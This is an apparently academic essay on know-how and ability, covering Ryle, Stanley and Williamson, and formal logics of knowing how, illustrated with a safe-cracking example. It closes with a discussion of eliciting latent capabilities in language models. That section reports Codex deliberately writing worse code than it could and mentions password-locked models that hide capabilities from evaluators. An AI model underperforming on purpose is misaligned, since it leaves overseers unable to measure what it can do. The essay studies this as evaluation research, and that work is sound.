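In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) argued that philosophers had overrated knowledge of facts. He compared people who use a concept well but can't state its rules to people who know their way around their own parish but can't read a map of it. He also argued that no set of truths would turn a stupid player of a game into a clever one. Intellectualists, by contrast, hold that know-how is knowledge of facts.

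Ryle's best-known argument against them is that their view leads to an infinite regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one version, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone who does X uses her knowledge of how to do X.
2. If know-how is knowledge of facts, she is using her knowledge of some fact p.
3. To use her knowledge of p, she must contemplate p.
4. Contemplating p is also something she does, so she uses her knowledge of how to contemplate p.
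5. That is knowledge of another fact, q, which she must also contemplate, and so on without end.

Nobody could contemplate infinitely many facts before acting, so at least one of the assumptions is false. Ryle rejects the assumption that know-how is knowledge of facts.

In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) defend that assumption and reject others. They think the first step is plausible only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips doesn't. The fourth step then fails, because people can contemplate a fact without intending to. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red, but she needn't have intended to think about it. Carl Ginet had already questioned the third step, pointing out that someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door without considering that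 this will open it.

A weaker version of the argument replaces the premise about contemplation with the premise that using a fact takes know-how. But then using know-how would seem to take further know-how, and Ryle's own view would lead to a regress too. The argument seems to refute only the idea that a separate act of thinking must come before every intelligent action. Some scholars believe this was all Ryle meant to show.

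Ryle had another regress argument, adapted from Lewis Carroll, that is harder to dismiss. A student understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. He accepts this too but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows, and adding more premises of the same kind won't help. Similarly, a computer program does nothing until a processor executes it, however long the program is. An intellectualist therefore has to explain how someone who knows the relevant fact is also in a position to act on it.

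### Knowing a way

Stanley and Williamson hold that S knows how to do X if and only if, for some way w, S knows that w is a way for S to do X. One way is enough, so a person who knows a single recipe knows how to make pasta. The main argument for this definition is linguistic. Someone who knows where to find an Italian newspaper knows a fact that answers the question "Where can I find one?" Similarly, someone who knows how to swim knows a fact that answers the question "How can I swim?"

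The obvious objection is that such facts are too easy to learn. If an instructor points to a swimmer and says "That is a way you could swim", a beginner who believes her may learn a true answer to the question and still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson reply that the beginner doesn't grasp the fact in a practical way. They compare the beginner to a man who sees someone in a mirror whose trousers are on fire and doesn't realise that he is looking at himself. He believes that *that man's* trousers are on fire but not that *his own* are, though on their account both beliefs concern the same fact. Similarly, the beginner and the swimmer may know the same fact about a way of swimming, but only the swimmer grasps it under what they call a practical mode of presentation.

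Critics have found this notion obscure, and some suspect that it assumes the know-how it is supposed to explain. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it doesn't solve the problem of the beginner. Carlotta Pavese tries to make it clearer by comparing practical representations to computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations a system can perform and the ways it can combine them. Someone who represents a task practically therefore has instructions she can carry out for every part of it. This makes the notion less mysterious, but it also makes ability part of know-how, and Stanley and Williamson wanted to keep the two separate.

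The linguistic argument also has to account for other languages. Russian has a verb for knowing how, *umet'*, that never takes a question or a "that" clause. A Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John "knows how" to play the piano but doesn't "know to" (*umet'*) play it. An intellectualist can reply that "knows how" here means only that John knows how people in general play the piano.

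### What the system knows about the safe

Before it starts, the system knows that one of the 100 codes will open the safe. If the safe locks for good after a wrong code, this isn't enough for the system to know how to open it. Stanley and Williamson require the system to know of some particular way that it is a way to open the safe, and the system doesn't know this about any of the codes. (Logicians have operators for knowing how that also distinguish knowing that some code works from knowing of a particular code that it works.) If know-how is instead a reliable ability, the system lacks it because it would usually fail. Intellectualists and their opponents thus agree that the system doesn't know how to open this safe. The same is true on Schwarz's transparent reading, although that reading can be satisfied by less than knowledge of the code.

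With unlimited tries, the system can know how to open the safe without knowing the code, because it can know that entering the codes in order is a way to open it. Habgood-Coote offers a compromise that suits this case in *Knowledge-How, Abilities, and Questions*. He holds that knowing how to do something is an ability to work out, while acting, detailed answers to the question of how to do it. When code 36 fails, the system works out that it should enter 37 next.

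Suppose a program enters every possible code into a safe in order, only because an engineer built it to do so, and nothing in the program represents the safe. With unlimited tries, it will reliably open the safe. On the simplest version of the view that know-how is ability, the program knows how to open it, but on Stanley and Williamson's view it doesn't, because it knows nothing about safes.

A system that opens the door with 37 and remembers that entry then knows a much quicker way to open it, provided the owner doesn't change the code. If one lucky guess opened the safe that locks for good, the system now knows how to open that safe, although it didn't know how when it guessed. A system that keeps no record learns nothing about how to open the safe again.

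### Ability without know-how

Whether ability implies know-how is a separate question from whether know-how implies ability. Digestion looks like a counterexample to the claim that ability implies know-how, because people digest their food without knowing how to. In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) discusses this example, which comes from Stanley and Williamson. He adds that a woman may breathe in her sleep without knowing how to, and explains this by saying that breathing in her sleep is only marginally something she does. Someone who thinks that ability implies know-how could similarly say that digestion is a bodily process and not an action, so the power to digest isn't an ability in the relevant sense.

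That reply doesn't work for Stanley and Williamson's other example, the winner of a fair lottery. She entered on purpose but won by chance, so she doesn't know how to win the lottery. If Mandelkern is right that a successful attempt always shows a specific ability, she was still able to win it. A defender who also requires reliability can exclude the lottery winner, but not the philosopher Katherine Hawley's 2003 case of a woman who smokes to annoy Joe. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but she unconsciously taps on her cigarette pack whenever she smokes, and he can't stand the tapping. She succeeds whenever she tries, so the conditional analysis and the success view both imply that she can annoy Joe, even though she doesn't know how to annoy him.

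A natural explanation is that she can't annoy him *intentionally*. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that someone who does X intentionally knows how to do X. Hawley and Kieran Setiya go further and hold that someone knows how to do X if and only if they have the ability to do X intentionally. This is the most defensible form of the fourth view, because it allows for other kinds of ability, including lucky and accidental ones.

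The view is also of limited use to other people. Joe is just as annoyed as he would be if the woman understood what she was doing, and the owner of a safe loses just as much to a program with no knowledge of safes. Know-how matters more when circumstances change. If the woman ran out of cigarettes, she would probably give up, whereas someone who knew what annoyed Joe could tap on the table instead.

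### The ski instructor

The usual counterexample to the second claim, that know-how implies ability, is a ski instructor. Stanley and Williamson mention the case briefly, and *Knowing How and Being Able* (Barker 2024) examines a fuller version by John Bengson and Marc Moffett. In that version, Pat has taught complex stunts for twenty years, and some of his students have won medals, but he has never been able to do the stunts himself. When Bengson, Moffett and Jennifer Wright described Pat to 190 people, 81% judged that he knows how to do the stunts but is unable to do them.

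The survey is good evidence that people will say this, but it doesn't show what they mean by "knows how". Barker thinks they mean that Pat knows how *one* performs the stunts, while Stanley and Williamson's definition requires him to know a way for *him* to perform them. If broken skis are all that stops him, he may know such a way, but then he also has the ability and lacks only equipment. If he has severe arthritis, the methods he teaches are ways for his students to perform the stunts, but not for him. So Barker argues that, on Stanley and Williamson's own definition, Pat doesn't have know-how without ability.

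Bengson and Moffett anticipated this objection. They contrast Pat with Albert, an unathletic scientist who has studied which muscles a skier must contract. They say that Albert knows how one does the stunts, but only Pat knows how to do them, because Pat's state of mind could guide somebody in doing the stunts successfully and intentionally. Barker replies that Albert's knowledge could guide somebody too. If so, their account implies that Albert knows how to do the stunts, which few people would accept.

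The case is harder if the instructor has retired and could once ski the slopes himself. Hawley replies that know-how requires success in the relevant circumstances, which need not be the present ones. Glick (2012), in *Abilities and Know-How Attributions*, defends, with qualifications, the view that know-how is ability by distinguishing two sorts of ability. An injured expert may keep an internal ability that she currently can't exercise. Young (2017), in *Knowledge how, ability, and the type-token distinction*, similarly holds that someone who knows how may be unable to perform a particular action but must be able to perform actions of that type.

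Barker applies the same idea to a pianist who has lost her arms. A pastry chef with no butter still has the general ability to make laminated dough. Barker thinks the pianist also keeps the general ability to play the piano with hands, since she could play again if someone restored her hands. This preserves the claim that know-how implies ability, but only by treating hands as part of the pianist's circumstances, like the chef's butter, and most people would say she has lost the ability to play.

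Boylan (2024), in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able*, doesn't think appealing to normal circumstances always works either. He imagines a gymnast who invents a routine while taking a drug that makes her unusually strong. After she stops taking it, she still knows how to perform the routine but can't perform it in her normal condition.

Boylan concludes that "knows how" has two readings. Suppose the composer Rachmaninov permanently injures a finger. He remembers exactly how he used to play his Third Piano Concerto, so in one sense he still knows how to play it. But if he is choosing a programme for next month's tour and hasn't worked out how to play the concerto with his remaining fingers, it seems right to say that he knows how to play his Preludes but not the concerto. If he later succeeds, people will say that he has *relearned* how to play it, which would make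 no sense if he had known how on both readings all along.

The same thing happens with other questions. At midnight, a person may truthfully say either that she doesn't know where to buy a newspaper, or that she does know but the shops are shut. Boylan explains this by a silent "can" in "where to buy" and "how to play". On the indicative reading, the speaker holds all the facts fixed, so knowing how implies being able. On the subjunctive reading, the speaker sets aside some facts, including facts about a person's body, but not what the person knows or fails to know. Knowing how then implies only that the person *could* have been able.

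This explains why a missing code and a broken keypad are very different obstacles. If the system knows the code is 37 but the keypad is broken, it knows how to open the safe on the subjunctive reading but not on the indicative one. If the keypad works but the system doesn't know the code of the safe that locks permanently, it doesn't know how to open it on either reading. Boylan also thinks his account doesn't need practical modes of presentation. The beginner at the pool doesn't know how to swim because he isn't able to, and he lacks knowledge rather than strength.

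Requiring know-how still leaves open how reliable an agent must be. Boylan describes a player who hits the dartboard half the time, and finds it neither clearly true nor clearly false that she knows how to hit it. For such cases, a theory of know-how needs something like the threshold that the success view needs.

### Stating a method and carrying it out

Developers train language models on a great deal of text that explains how to do things, so a model may well state a method it can't carry out. A correct statement alone is therefore weak evidence of know-how. A model that repeats a paragraph from a skiing manual may have no more know-how than Albert, and if it has only memorised the wording, it may not even know the facts that Albert knows.

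A model can also do a task better than it can answer questions about it. In Hu and Frank's tests, models' probabilities often reflected grammar better than their answers to questions about grammar did. Such a model resembles Ryle's villager, who can find his way around the parish but can't read a map of it. An evaluator who only asked for explanations would underestimate the model's ability.

When a model states a method and then fails, Pavese's comparison with programs suggests how to find the reason. Suppose a model writes that it will enter the codes in order but fails to open the safe despite having unlimited tries. The evaluator can ask it to carry out single steps of the method. If it can't say which code comes after 36, it has described a method without knowing how to follow it. If it gets each step right when asked separately but loses its place in a long run, it seems to know how,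 and the obstacle is keeping track.

How much a slip matters depends on the task. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the other steps. If it adds up 100 numbers one at a time, it has only about a 37% chance of finishing without a slip. When it tries codes on the safe, a slip might mean that it enters an old code instead of the next one and then carries on as planned. It then misses the right code only if it slips on the step where it should enter that code, so it has a 99% chance of opening the safe in one pass. The model may therefore understand both methods equally well but be reliable only at opening the safe.

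Some methods are too long for anyone to finish. Bengson and Moffett describe Louis, a mathematician who knows an algorithm for finding any digit of pi but could never reach the digit in position 10^46. They regard this as know-how without ability. Barker replies that Louis can start the calculation, and that in doing so he exercises the ability that corresponds to his know-how, though he will never finish. This may be right about Louis's mathematical skill, but someone who needed the digit still wouldn't get it. Similarly, a model that follows a correct method until its time or budget runs out may know how to do the task, but it leaves the task unfinished.

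## Plans and strategies in formal logic

In most of logicians' theories of ability, an agent can bring about an outcome if and only if it has a plan that guarantees the outcome. The theories differ in what counts as a plan and in how much the agent must know about it, and these differences matter a great deal in the safe example.

### A choice that guarantees the outcome

Brown's answer to Kenny's card example already required that the outcome be guaranteed. He held that an agent can do X if X happens in every case in at least one accessible set. *A Logic of Knowing How* (Wang 2015) interprets each set as the possible outcomes of one action. Ability then has the form "there is an action such that X happens in all its possible outcomes", which logicians abbreviate as ∃∀.

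Nuel Belnap, John Horty and others developed a similar idea in logics of "seeing to it that" (STIT). They picture time as a tree with one past and many possible futures. Each of an agent's choices at a given moment rules out some of these futures, and the agent sees to it that X if X happens in every future that remains. In a 1995 version, Horty and Belnap added that X must not already be inevitable, so nobody sees to it that the sun rises. An agent is able to see to it that X if at least one of its available choices would count as doing so.

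Under STIT, as in Brown's account with the code held fixed, a system that doesn't know the code is still able to open the safe that locks for good. The owner chose the code in the past, so it is the same in every possible future. If the lock instead drew a new code at random just after each entry, the system would not be able to open the safe, because no choice would guarantee that it opened.

### A strategy that works whatever others do

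Most plans take several steps, and other agents may interfere. In the late 1990s Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) to deal with such cases. *Computationally Feasible Strategies* (Dima and Jamroga, 2023) describes the usual kind of model. It has a finite set of states, and every agent has at least one available action in each state. The agents act simultaneously, and their actions together determine the next state. A strategy fixes an agent's action after every possible history.

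The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group A have strategies that make φ true on every path that may result, whatever the other agents do. The owner of a safe wants ⟨⟨system⟩⟩F open to be false, where "F open" means that the safe is open at some time. Dima and Jamroga give the similar example of a file system in which no strategy lets an intruder log in as another user.

If the owner can reset the code at the same moment as each of the system's entries, the system has no strategy that guarantees the door will open, and the owner has none that guarantees it will stay closed. Her code might differ from the system's entry every time, or it might match at some point. If she picked codes at random, the system would almost certainly get in eventually. ATL still implies that the system can't open the safe, because there is a path on which every entry is wrong.

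Basic ATL also assumes that the agents know which state they are in. If an ordinary safe's code is 37, the system's strategy can therefore be to enter 37. Under ATL, then, the system is able to open the safe, as it was in STIT.

### Knowing that a strategy exists

Logicians represent knowledge by grouping together the states that an agent can't tell apart. The agent knows that φ if and only if φ is true in every state in the same group as the current state. Before its first try, the system can't tell apart the 100 states that differ only in the code. It knows that the door is closed, because the door is closed in all of them, but it doesn't know that the code is 37.

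The system does know that some code opens the door. *Beyond knowing that* (Wang, 2016) explains how this differs from knowing the code, using formulas from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. A detective who finds a body, b, with a knife in its back usually knows that there is a murderer long before she knows who it is. K∃x M(x, b) means that she knows that b has a murderer, while ∃x K M(x, b) means that there is a particular person whom she knows to be the murderer. At the safe, the system knows that some code opens the door because there is one in each of the 100 states, but there is no particular code that it knows will open the door, because no single code works in all 100.

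If a strategy may depend on the state, the system can appear to pass even this test. For example, one strategy is to enter 00 in the state where the code is 00, 01 where it is 01, and so on. This strategy opens the safe in all 100 states, so the system knows that it works. But the system can't follow it, because it can't tell which state it is in. The definition therefore has to require a uniform strategy, which prescribes the same action in all situations that the agent can't tell apart.

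To know how to achieve an outcome, an agent needs a single uniform strategy that succeeds in every state it considers possible. It isn't enough for each state to have its own uniform strategy that works there. "Enter 37" is uniform, since it prescribes 37 whatever the code is, and it opens the safe if the code is 37. Each of the other 99 states also has a uniform strategy that works. So the system knows that it has a uniform strategy that would work, but doesn't know what to enter. *Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) points out that for this reason we can't express know-how just by combining an operator for knowledge with one for ability.

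The computer scientist Robert Moore built a similar requirement into his 1985 theory of knowledge and action. In 2004 Wojciech Jamroga and Wiebe van der Hoek applied the idea to ATL, where an agent may know that it has a suitable strategy without knowing which strategy it is.

### Wang's definition of knowing how

Wang combines these requirements in a single operator. His models are graphs in which arrows labelled with actions lead from one state to another. If two arrows with the same label leave a state, the agent can't control which result the action will have. The graph represents what the agent knows about its actions.

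Kh(ψ, φ) means that the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ. It is true if and only if there is a finite sequence of actions σ that meets two conditions in every state where ψ is true:

- σ is strongly executable from that state, which means that the agent can carry it through whatever results its actions have.
- φ is true in every state in which σ may end.

A sequence of actions is strongly executable if, at every step, the next action is available wherever the agent may have ended up. Suppose action a may lead to either of two rooms, and action b is possible in only one of them. An agent who tries to do a and then b may reach her goal, but she may also get stuck after a, so the sequence is not strongly executable.

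The same sequence has to work from every ψ-state, so the agent doesn't need to know which one it is in. Wang imagines someone lost on one floor of a building. If moving right and then up on the map leads to safety from every place she might be, she knows how to reach safety. In another of his examples, a doctor knows a patient's symptom but not its cause. Giving treatment a and then b cures the patient if the symptom has one cause, giving b and then a cures him if it has another, and the wrong treatment may kill him. The doctor knows that one of the two orders would work, but she doesn't know how to cure the patient.

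If the safe allows any number of tries and stays open once it has opened, the system can enter every code from 00 to 99 in order. The keypad always accepts another entry, so this sequence is strongly executable. If the code is 37, the first 37 entries change nothing, the 38th opens the door, and the other 62 leave it open. The same holds for every other code, so Kh(closed, open) is true. A sequence works if and only if it contains all 100 codes, because one that omits a code fails in the state with that code.

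No such plan exists for the safe that locks permanently after one wrong code. The empty sequence leaves the safe closed. Any other sequence begins with a code that is wrong in 99 of the 100 states, and in those states the safe locks.

"The system knows how to open the safe, given that the code is 37" is true whether or not the system knows the code, because the sequence has to work only in the state where the code is 37. Wang includes the condition ψ because people's claims to know how to do something usually depend on conditions they don't mention. For example, a traveller who says she knows how to get from the airport to the centre of Taipei assumes that public transport is running. But if ψ includes what the agent needs to find out, the truth of Kh(ψ, φ) doesn't help the agent. Wang suggests a more demanding operator that also requires the agent to know ψ.

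Wang's most important axiom is Kh(p, r) ∧ Kh(r, q) → Kh(p, q), where "∧" means "and". If σ always leads from p-states to r-states, and another sequence η always leads from r-states to q-states, then σ followed by η always leads from p-states to q-states. The agent can't get stuck during σ, and it can complete η wherever σ ends. So a system that knows how to get from the street into a strongroom, and how to open the safe once inside, knows how to open the safe starting from the street.

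Wang's operator puts no conditions on what happens between the start and the end. *Achieving while maintaining* (Li and Wang 2016) adds a condition that must hold along the way, since people often want to know how to win a game fairly or get rich without breaking the law. If the safe with unlimited tries sounds an alarm after ten wrong codes, the system still knows how to open it, but not how to open it without setting off the alarm. The axiom about joining plans then needs an extra premise, that the condition also holds in the state where one plan ends and the other begins, because that state is now in the middle of the combined plan.

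A keypad that stops working when the door opens causes an odder problem. If the code is 37, the system can't enter 38 after it, so entering all 100 codes is no longer strongly executable. Wang's definition then implies that the system doesn't know how to open this safe, only because it may succeed before finishing the plan. *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (Areces, Fervari and colleagues, 2023) mentions a weaker operator that solves the problem by allowing a plan to stop partway, provided that the agent has reached its goal wherever the plan stops.

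### Strategies that respond to what happens

A fixed sequence can't respond to anything that happens along the way. For example, a safe might allow unlimited tries but lock again if someone enters a wrong code while it is open. After a fixed sequence, the door is open only if the last code was right, and no code is right in all 100 states. Wang's definition implies that the system doesn't know how to open this safe either, although it could try each code in turn and stop when the door opened.

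Fervari and colleagues therefore replace the sequence with a strategy, which assigns an action to some of the situations that the agent can tell apart. The agent stops when it reaches a situation with no assigned action. Each assigned action must be possible in every state that the agent can't tell apart from the one it is in. The agent knows how to achieve φ, written Kh φ, if and only if it has a strategy that always ends after finitely many steps in a situation where the agent knows that φ is true.

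In their main example, a doctor has to treat a patient who is in pain and may have an allergy. Pills will cure the pain if he has no allergy, but may do nothing if he has one. Surgery will cure it if he has the allergy, but isn't an option otherwise. The doctor can test for the allergy and then choose, so she knows how to cure the pain. Without the test, she would know only that some treatment would work. Similarly, the system knows how to open the safe that can lock again. Its strategy is to enter the next code if the door is closed and to stop if it is open.

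To follow this strategy, the system has to know which codes it has already tried. If it keeps no record and the door looks the same after every failure, it can't tell the closed states apart, so a uniform strategy has to prescribe the same code in all of them. A system that keeps entering 37 will never open a safe whose code is 52, so it doesn't know how to open even the safe that stays open. Wang's definition gives the opposite result, because his graphs don't show what the agent can tell apart while it carries out a sequence. If the safe displayed the number of failed tries, the system could enter that number each time, and it would know how to open the safe without any memory of its own.

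Fervari and colleagues give a complete set of axioms for their logic, including Kh p → K Kh p, which means that an agent that knows how to achieve p knows that it knows how. The axiom holds because the agent's strategy has to work in every state the agent can't tell apart from the actual one, so the agent also knows how to achieve p in each of those states. This requirement is one way knowing how differs from ordinary ability. Schwarz's Dotty, who believes that her unlocked door is locked, can surely open it. But if she can't tell an unlocked door from a locked one, none of her strategies opens the door in every state she has to consider, so she doesn't know how to open it in this sense.

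Another axiom is Kh Kh p → Kh p. If an agent knows how to get into a position where it will know how to achieve p, then it already knows how to achieve p. Suppose the code for the safe that locks for good is on paper in an unlocked drawer. The system doesn't know which code it will enter, but it knows how to find out, so it knows how to open the safe. No fixed sequence of actions would work, because the right entry depends on the code on the paper.

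This axiom is harder to prove than Wang's, because the agent may need different strategies in the positions it reaches, and these strategies may conflict. For example, suppose two adjoining rooms, A and B, each have an exit to the street. An agent in A can get out by going through B, and an agent in B can get out by going through A. An agent that simply follows both strategies will go back and forth between the rooms forever. Fervari and colleagues avoid this by putting the strategies in order and using each one only where the earlier ones don't specify an action. If the strategy for A comes first, the agent leaves by the exit in B, whichever room it starts in.

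Someone who knows that p and knows that q also knows that both are true. Know-how doesn't combine in this way. Suppose a safe has an upper and a lower compartment, the system knows both codes, and opening either compartment locks the other for good. The model needs only three states:

| State | Upper open (p) | Lower open (q) | Available actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | No | Enter the upper code, which leads to U; enter the lower code, which leads to L |
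| U | Yes | No | None |
| L | No | Yes | None |

At the start, Kh p is true because the system can enter the upper code, and Kh q is true because it can enter the lower one. But Kh(p ∧ q) is false, because the two compartments are never open at the same time. Fervari and colleagues cite the example of a person who knows how to get drunk and knows how to drive, but doesn't know how to drive when drunk. Likewise, if a model can write fast programs and can write correct ones, an evaluator should not assume that it can write a program that is both.

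### Knowing how with several agents

When there are several agents, the operator can be nested so that one agent's know-how concerns another's. Li and Wang (2021), in *Knowing How to Plan*, describe a doctor who can arrange a special scan but can't interpret it, and a doctor in another city who can interpret the scan and treat the patient. Neither alone knows how to cure the patient. But the first doctor knows how to make the second doctor know how to cure the patient, written Kh₁Kh₂ cured. The cure still depends on the second doctor's cooperation. The same notation can express the goal of a safe's owner, who wants to know how to leave the safe closed and the system not knowing how to open it, written Kh₁(closed ∧ ¬Kh₂ open).

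A group may also know how to do something that none of its members knows how to do. If one system knows only the first digit of the code and another only the second, neither knows how to open the safe that locks for good, but together they do if they pool their knowledge. *Distributed Knowing How* (Liu and Wang, 2025) gives a logic for this kind of know-how. In this logic, a group's strategies can include actions that some of its members can perform only together, such as turning two keys at the same moment.

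### A plan that works 99% of the time

All these definitions require a plan that never fails, so, like Boylan's account of ability, they don't account for differences in the odds of success. Under them, a system is unable to open a safe that locks permanently after 99 wrong codes, just as it is unable to open one that allows only one try, because it has no plan that is certain to open either. Wang doesn't want to count lottery winners as able to win, since they can't guarantee a win, and he leaves probability to later work.

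Wang can partly reply using the condition ψ. He remarks that one person may know better how to swim than another if she can swim in a more hostile environment, which means that her know-how depends on a weaker condition. With 99 tries, the system knows how to open the safe given that the code isn't 99. With one try, it knows how only given a particular code, such as 00. If every code is equally likely, these conditions have probabilities of 99% and 1%, the same as the system's chances of success. So if the results of the agent's actions are fixed, we can recover the best success rate from the probability of the condition. This doesn't work if the results are a matter of chance. Someone who wins unless a die shows a six has about an 83% chance of winning, but no fact about the situation before the throw guarantees that she will.

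A logic that accepts any plan with at least, say, a 99% chance of success can't keep Wang's axioms unchanged, because the axiom about joining plans would fail. If two plans each succeed 99% of the time, independently of each other, both will succeed only about 98% of the time. An agent could therefore know how to do each part of a task without knowing how to do the whole.

### Whether anyone can find the plan

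The definitions also require only that a plan exists. Wang acknowledges that an agent may therefore count as knowing how to do something just because its actions happen to include a good plan. He calls this a new kind of logical omniscience.

Suppose the safe that locks for good displays the product of two large primes, and the code is the last two digits of the smaller one. The system can tell different displays apart, and each display determines the code. So a uniform strategy always works, and the logic of Fervari and colleagues implies that the system knows how to open the safe. But if the product has 600 digits, no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer find the primes in a reasonable time.

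Dima and Jamroga treat a strategy as a program that must choose each action within a limit on computing time. They consider a family of models of increasing size, such as safes that display products with more and more digits, and ask whether one program would succeed in all of them within the limit. They prove that agents can do strictly more in exponential time than in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A program that tries possible factors one by one needs exponential time, and nobody knows whether an ordinary computer could find the factors in polynomial time.

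Even a fast strategy may exist without the agent knowing about it. In Dima and Jamroga's example, a coffee machine counts how many times its users ask for sugar. It then computes the Fibonacci number in that position, where each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it. Bob chooses last, and he gets sugar if and only if the number is odd. He can work out the number in the obvious way and then decide whether to ask for sugar, but the time this takes grows roughly as 1.618ⁿ, where n is the number of cups. For 100 cups, 1.618ⁿ is about 8 × 10²⁰. But every third Fibonacci number is even and the others are odd, so Bob only has to check whether the count is divisible by three, which is much faster. By Dima and Jamroga's definition, he has the ability in polynomial time whether or not he has noticed this.

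Other logicians have limited the length of the plan. They might, for instance, require an espresso recipe to have at most ten symbols. Dima and Jamroga object that it is arbitrary to accept a plan with ten symbols and reject one with eleven. The length also depends on the language the plan is written in. The plan for the safe takes 200 digits to write out in full, but "count up from 00" describes it in four words.

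These logics are about whether a plan exists, so they don't settle what to say about a system that succeeds without having one. One example is the earlier program that enters every code in order although nothing in it represents the safe. If the graph shows what the program would do, then there is a plan that opens the safe, and Kh(closed, open) is true. Wang, however, intends the graph to represent the agent's own knowledge of its actions, and the program has no such knowledge. The formula and the graph could be the same under either interpretation, so an evaluator has to say what the graph represents.

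Even with a complete graph, it can be hard to work out whether a plan exists. Areces and colleagues report that for Wang's logic this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially. Part of the difficulty is that the agent may be in any of several states after each action, and 100 states have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations. Li and Wang give a polynomial-time method for plans that depend on what the agent knows, but their models already specify which states each agent can't tell apart. *The Model Checking Problem for Distributed Knowing How is $\Delta^p_2$-Complete* (2026) deals with the know-how of groups. Its result means roughly that a computer could solve the problem in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has a complete graph of this kind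 for a large AI system, so these results don't yet help evaluators much.

Logicians also ask whether any model would make a given sentence true. *Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete* (2026) shows that this problem is NP-complete for fixed sequences of actions. Li (2023) shows in *Tableaux for the Logic of Strategically Knowing How* that it is PSPACE-complete for strategies, and so probably harder. Li also reports that ten notions of a plan lead to the same logic, although one of them needs an extra axiom if the models are finite. But notions that obey the same laws may still give different answers about a particular safe, so the axioms don't determine which notion to use.

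### Plans the agent can't tell apart

An agent may have a good plan but confuse it with a bad one. Areces and colleagues describe a cook who can use nine methods of mixing, such as beating, folding and whipping, but doesn't realise that they sometimes produce different results. Her cakes turn out well when she happens to use the right method, but she doesn't know how to bake a cake. Another cook might think that the order of the ingredients doesn't matter, or that she can open the oven as often as she likes.

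Areces and colleagues therefore group together the plans that an agent can't tell apart. On their definition, Kh(ψ, φ) is true if and only if there is a group in which every plan is strongly executable from every ψ-state and always ends in a φ-state. They also leave out plans that the agent isn't aware of, which partly answers the objection about omniscience.

Two of Wang's axioms no longer hold. One implies that an agent knows how to achieve anything that is already true, by doing nothing. Wang admits that people wouldn't normally say they know how to digest by doing nothing, and he suggests a stronger operator that excludes outcomes ψ already guarantees. The other axiom is about joining plans. Areces and colleagues think giving it up is an advantage, because an agent may know how to do both parts of a task without having worked out how to put them together.

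Suppose the system can see the code 37 but thinks that the order of the digits doesn't matter, so it can't tell "enter 37" from "enter 73". Only one of these plans opens the safe that locks for good after a wrong entry, so the system doesn't know how to open that safe. If the safe instead allows a second try and stays open once opened, the system knows how to open it, because it can enter both numbers and the safe will end up open whichever it enters first. At the safe that locks for good, the system already has the code and the keypad, and it would know how to open the safe if it were told to enter the digits in the order they appear.

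## When elicitation reveals an ability and when it adds one

The system that confuses 37 with 73 would succeed with one sentence of advice, and a system with no information about the code would also succeed with one sentence, "The code is 37". It seems natural to say that the advice brings out an ability the first system almost had, while telling the second system the code gives it something it lacked. Evaluators of language models constantly face this distinction because they usually help a model in some way before they measure it.

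### The definition in the Codex paper

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI. An appendix defines a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity to do it, even if that capacity is latent (not shown in the model's ordinary output). A model meets this definition if someone can get it to do the task by changing the prompt, fine-tuning the model (training it further) on far less data than its original training used, editing its internals, or using some other technique that draws on latent capabilities instead of adding new ones. A model also meets the definition if it is capable of a second task that it can do only by doing the first.

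The researchers wanted to show that Codex sometimes wrote worse code than it could. They gave it 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. When the examples contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than when they were correct, and the gap was larger in larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. The researchers concluded that Codex could have written better code after the buggy examples. They thought it unlikely that the examples were too unfamiliar for it to do so, because its training data contained plenty of similar bugs.

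Barnes, in *Call for research on evaluating alignment (funding + advice available)*, repeats the definition and suggests a limit on prompts. If a new prompt gives no further information about the task, and so wouldn't help a human do better, any improvement shows that the model was underperforming. Rephrasing a question as a text to complete meets this condition, unlike adding "The code is 37". The limit is useful, but it depends on which human the evaluator chooses. A French–English dictionary would greatly help someone who speaks no French but hardly help someone bilingual.

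The condition about a second task is harder to apply. Adding three-digit numbers seems to require adding single digits, so a model that can add three-digit numbers should be capable of adding single digits. But someone who sees only the model's answers can't be sure that it works out the single-digit sums separately. Even if it does, it may be unable to report them, just as a cyclist can balance without being able to say which way she is steering. Success at three-digit addition would then show that the model adds single digits internally, but not that anyone can get it to print the results.

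The definition is also circular. It covers only techniques that draw on latent capabilities, so an evaluator must know whether a capability was latent before using a technique as evidence that it was. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the definition has various problems.

### Why the help needs a limit

Given enough data and computing power, a developer can teach a model almost anything. If all training counted as elicitation, a network with random parameters would already have every ability that training could give it. Requiring elicitation to use far less data than the original training doesn't exclude much. If the original training used ten trillion tokens, a model could still learn a great deal from 1% of that amount, which is 100 billion tokens, or about a million books of 100,000 tokens each.

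*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* the capability if at least one reasonable prompt gets the model to exhibit it. A prompt is unreasonable if it effectively provides the capability. For translating single words from French, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not.

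On this definition, a model lacks any capability that only fine-tuning can bring out. The definition covers what people could exploit through prompts alone. Someone who can download the model's parameters and train it further may be able to exploit much more, and for that person the Codex definition is a better guide. So whether a model has a dangerous capability may depend partly on who has access to it.

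### How much data, and how much information

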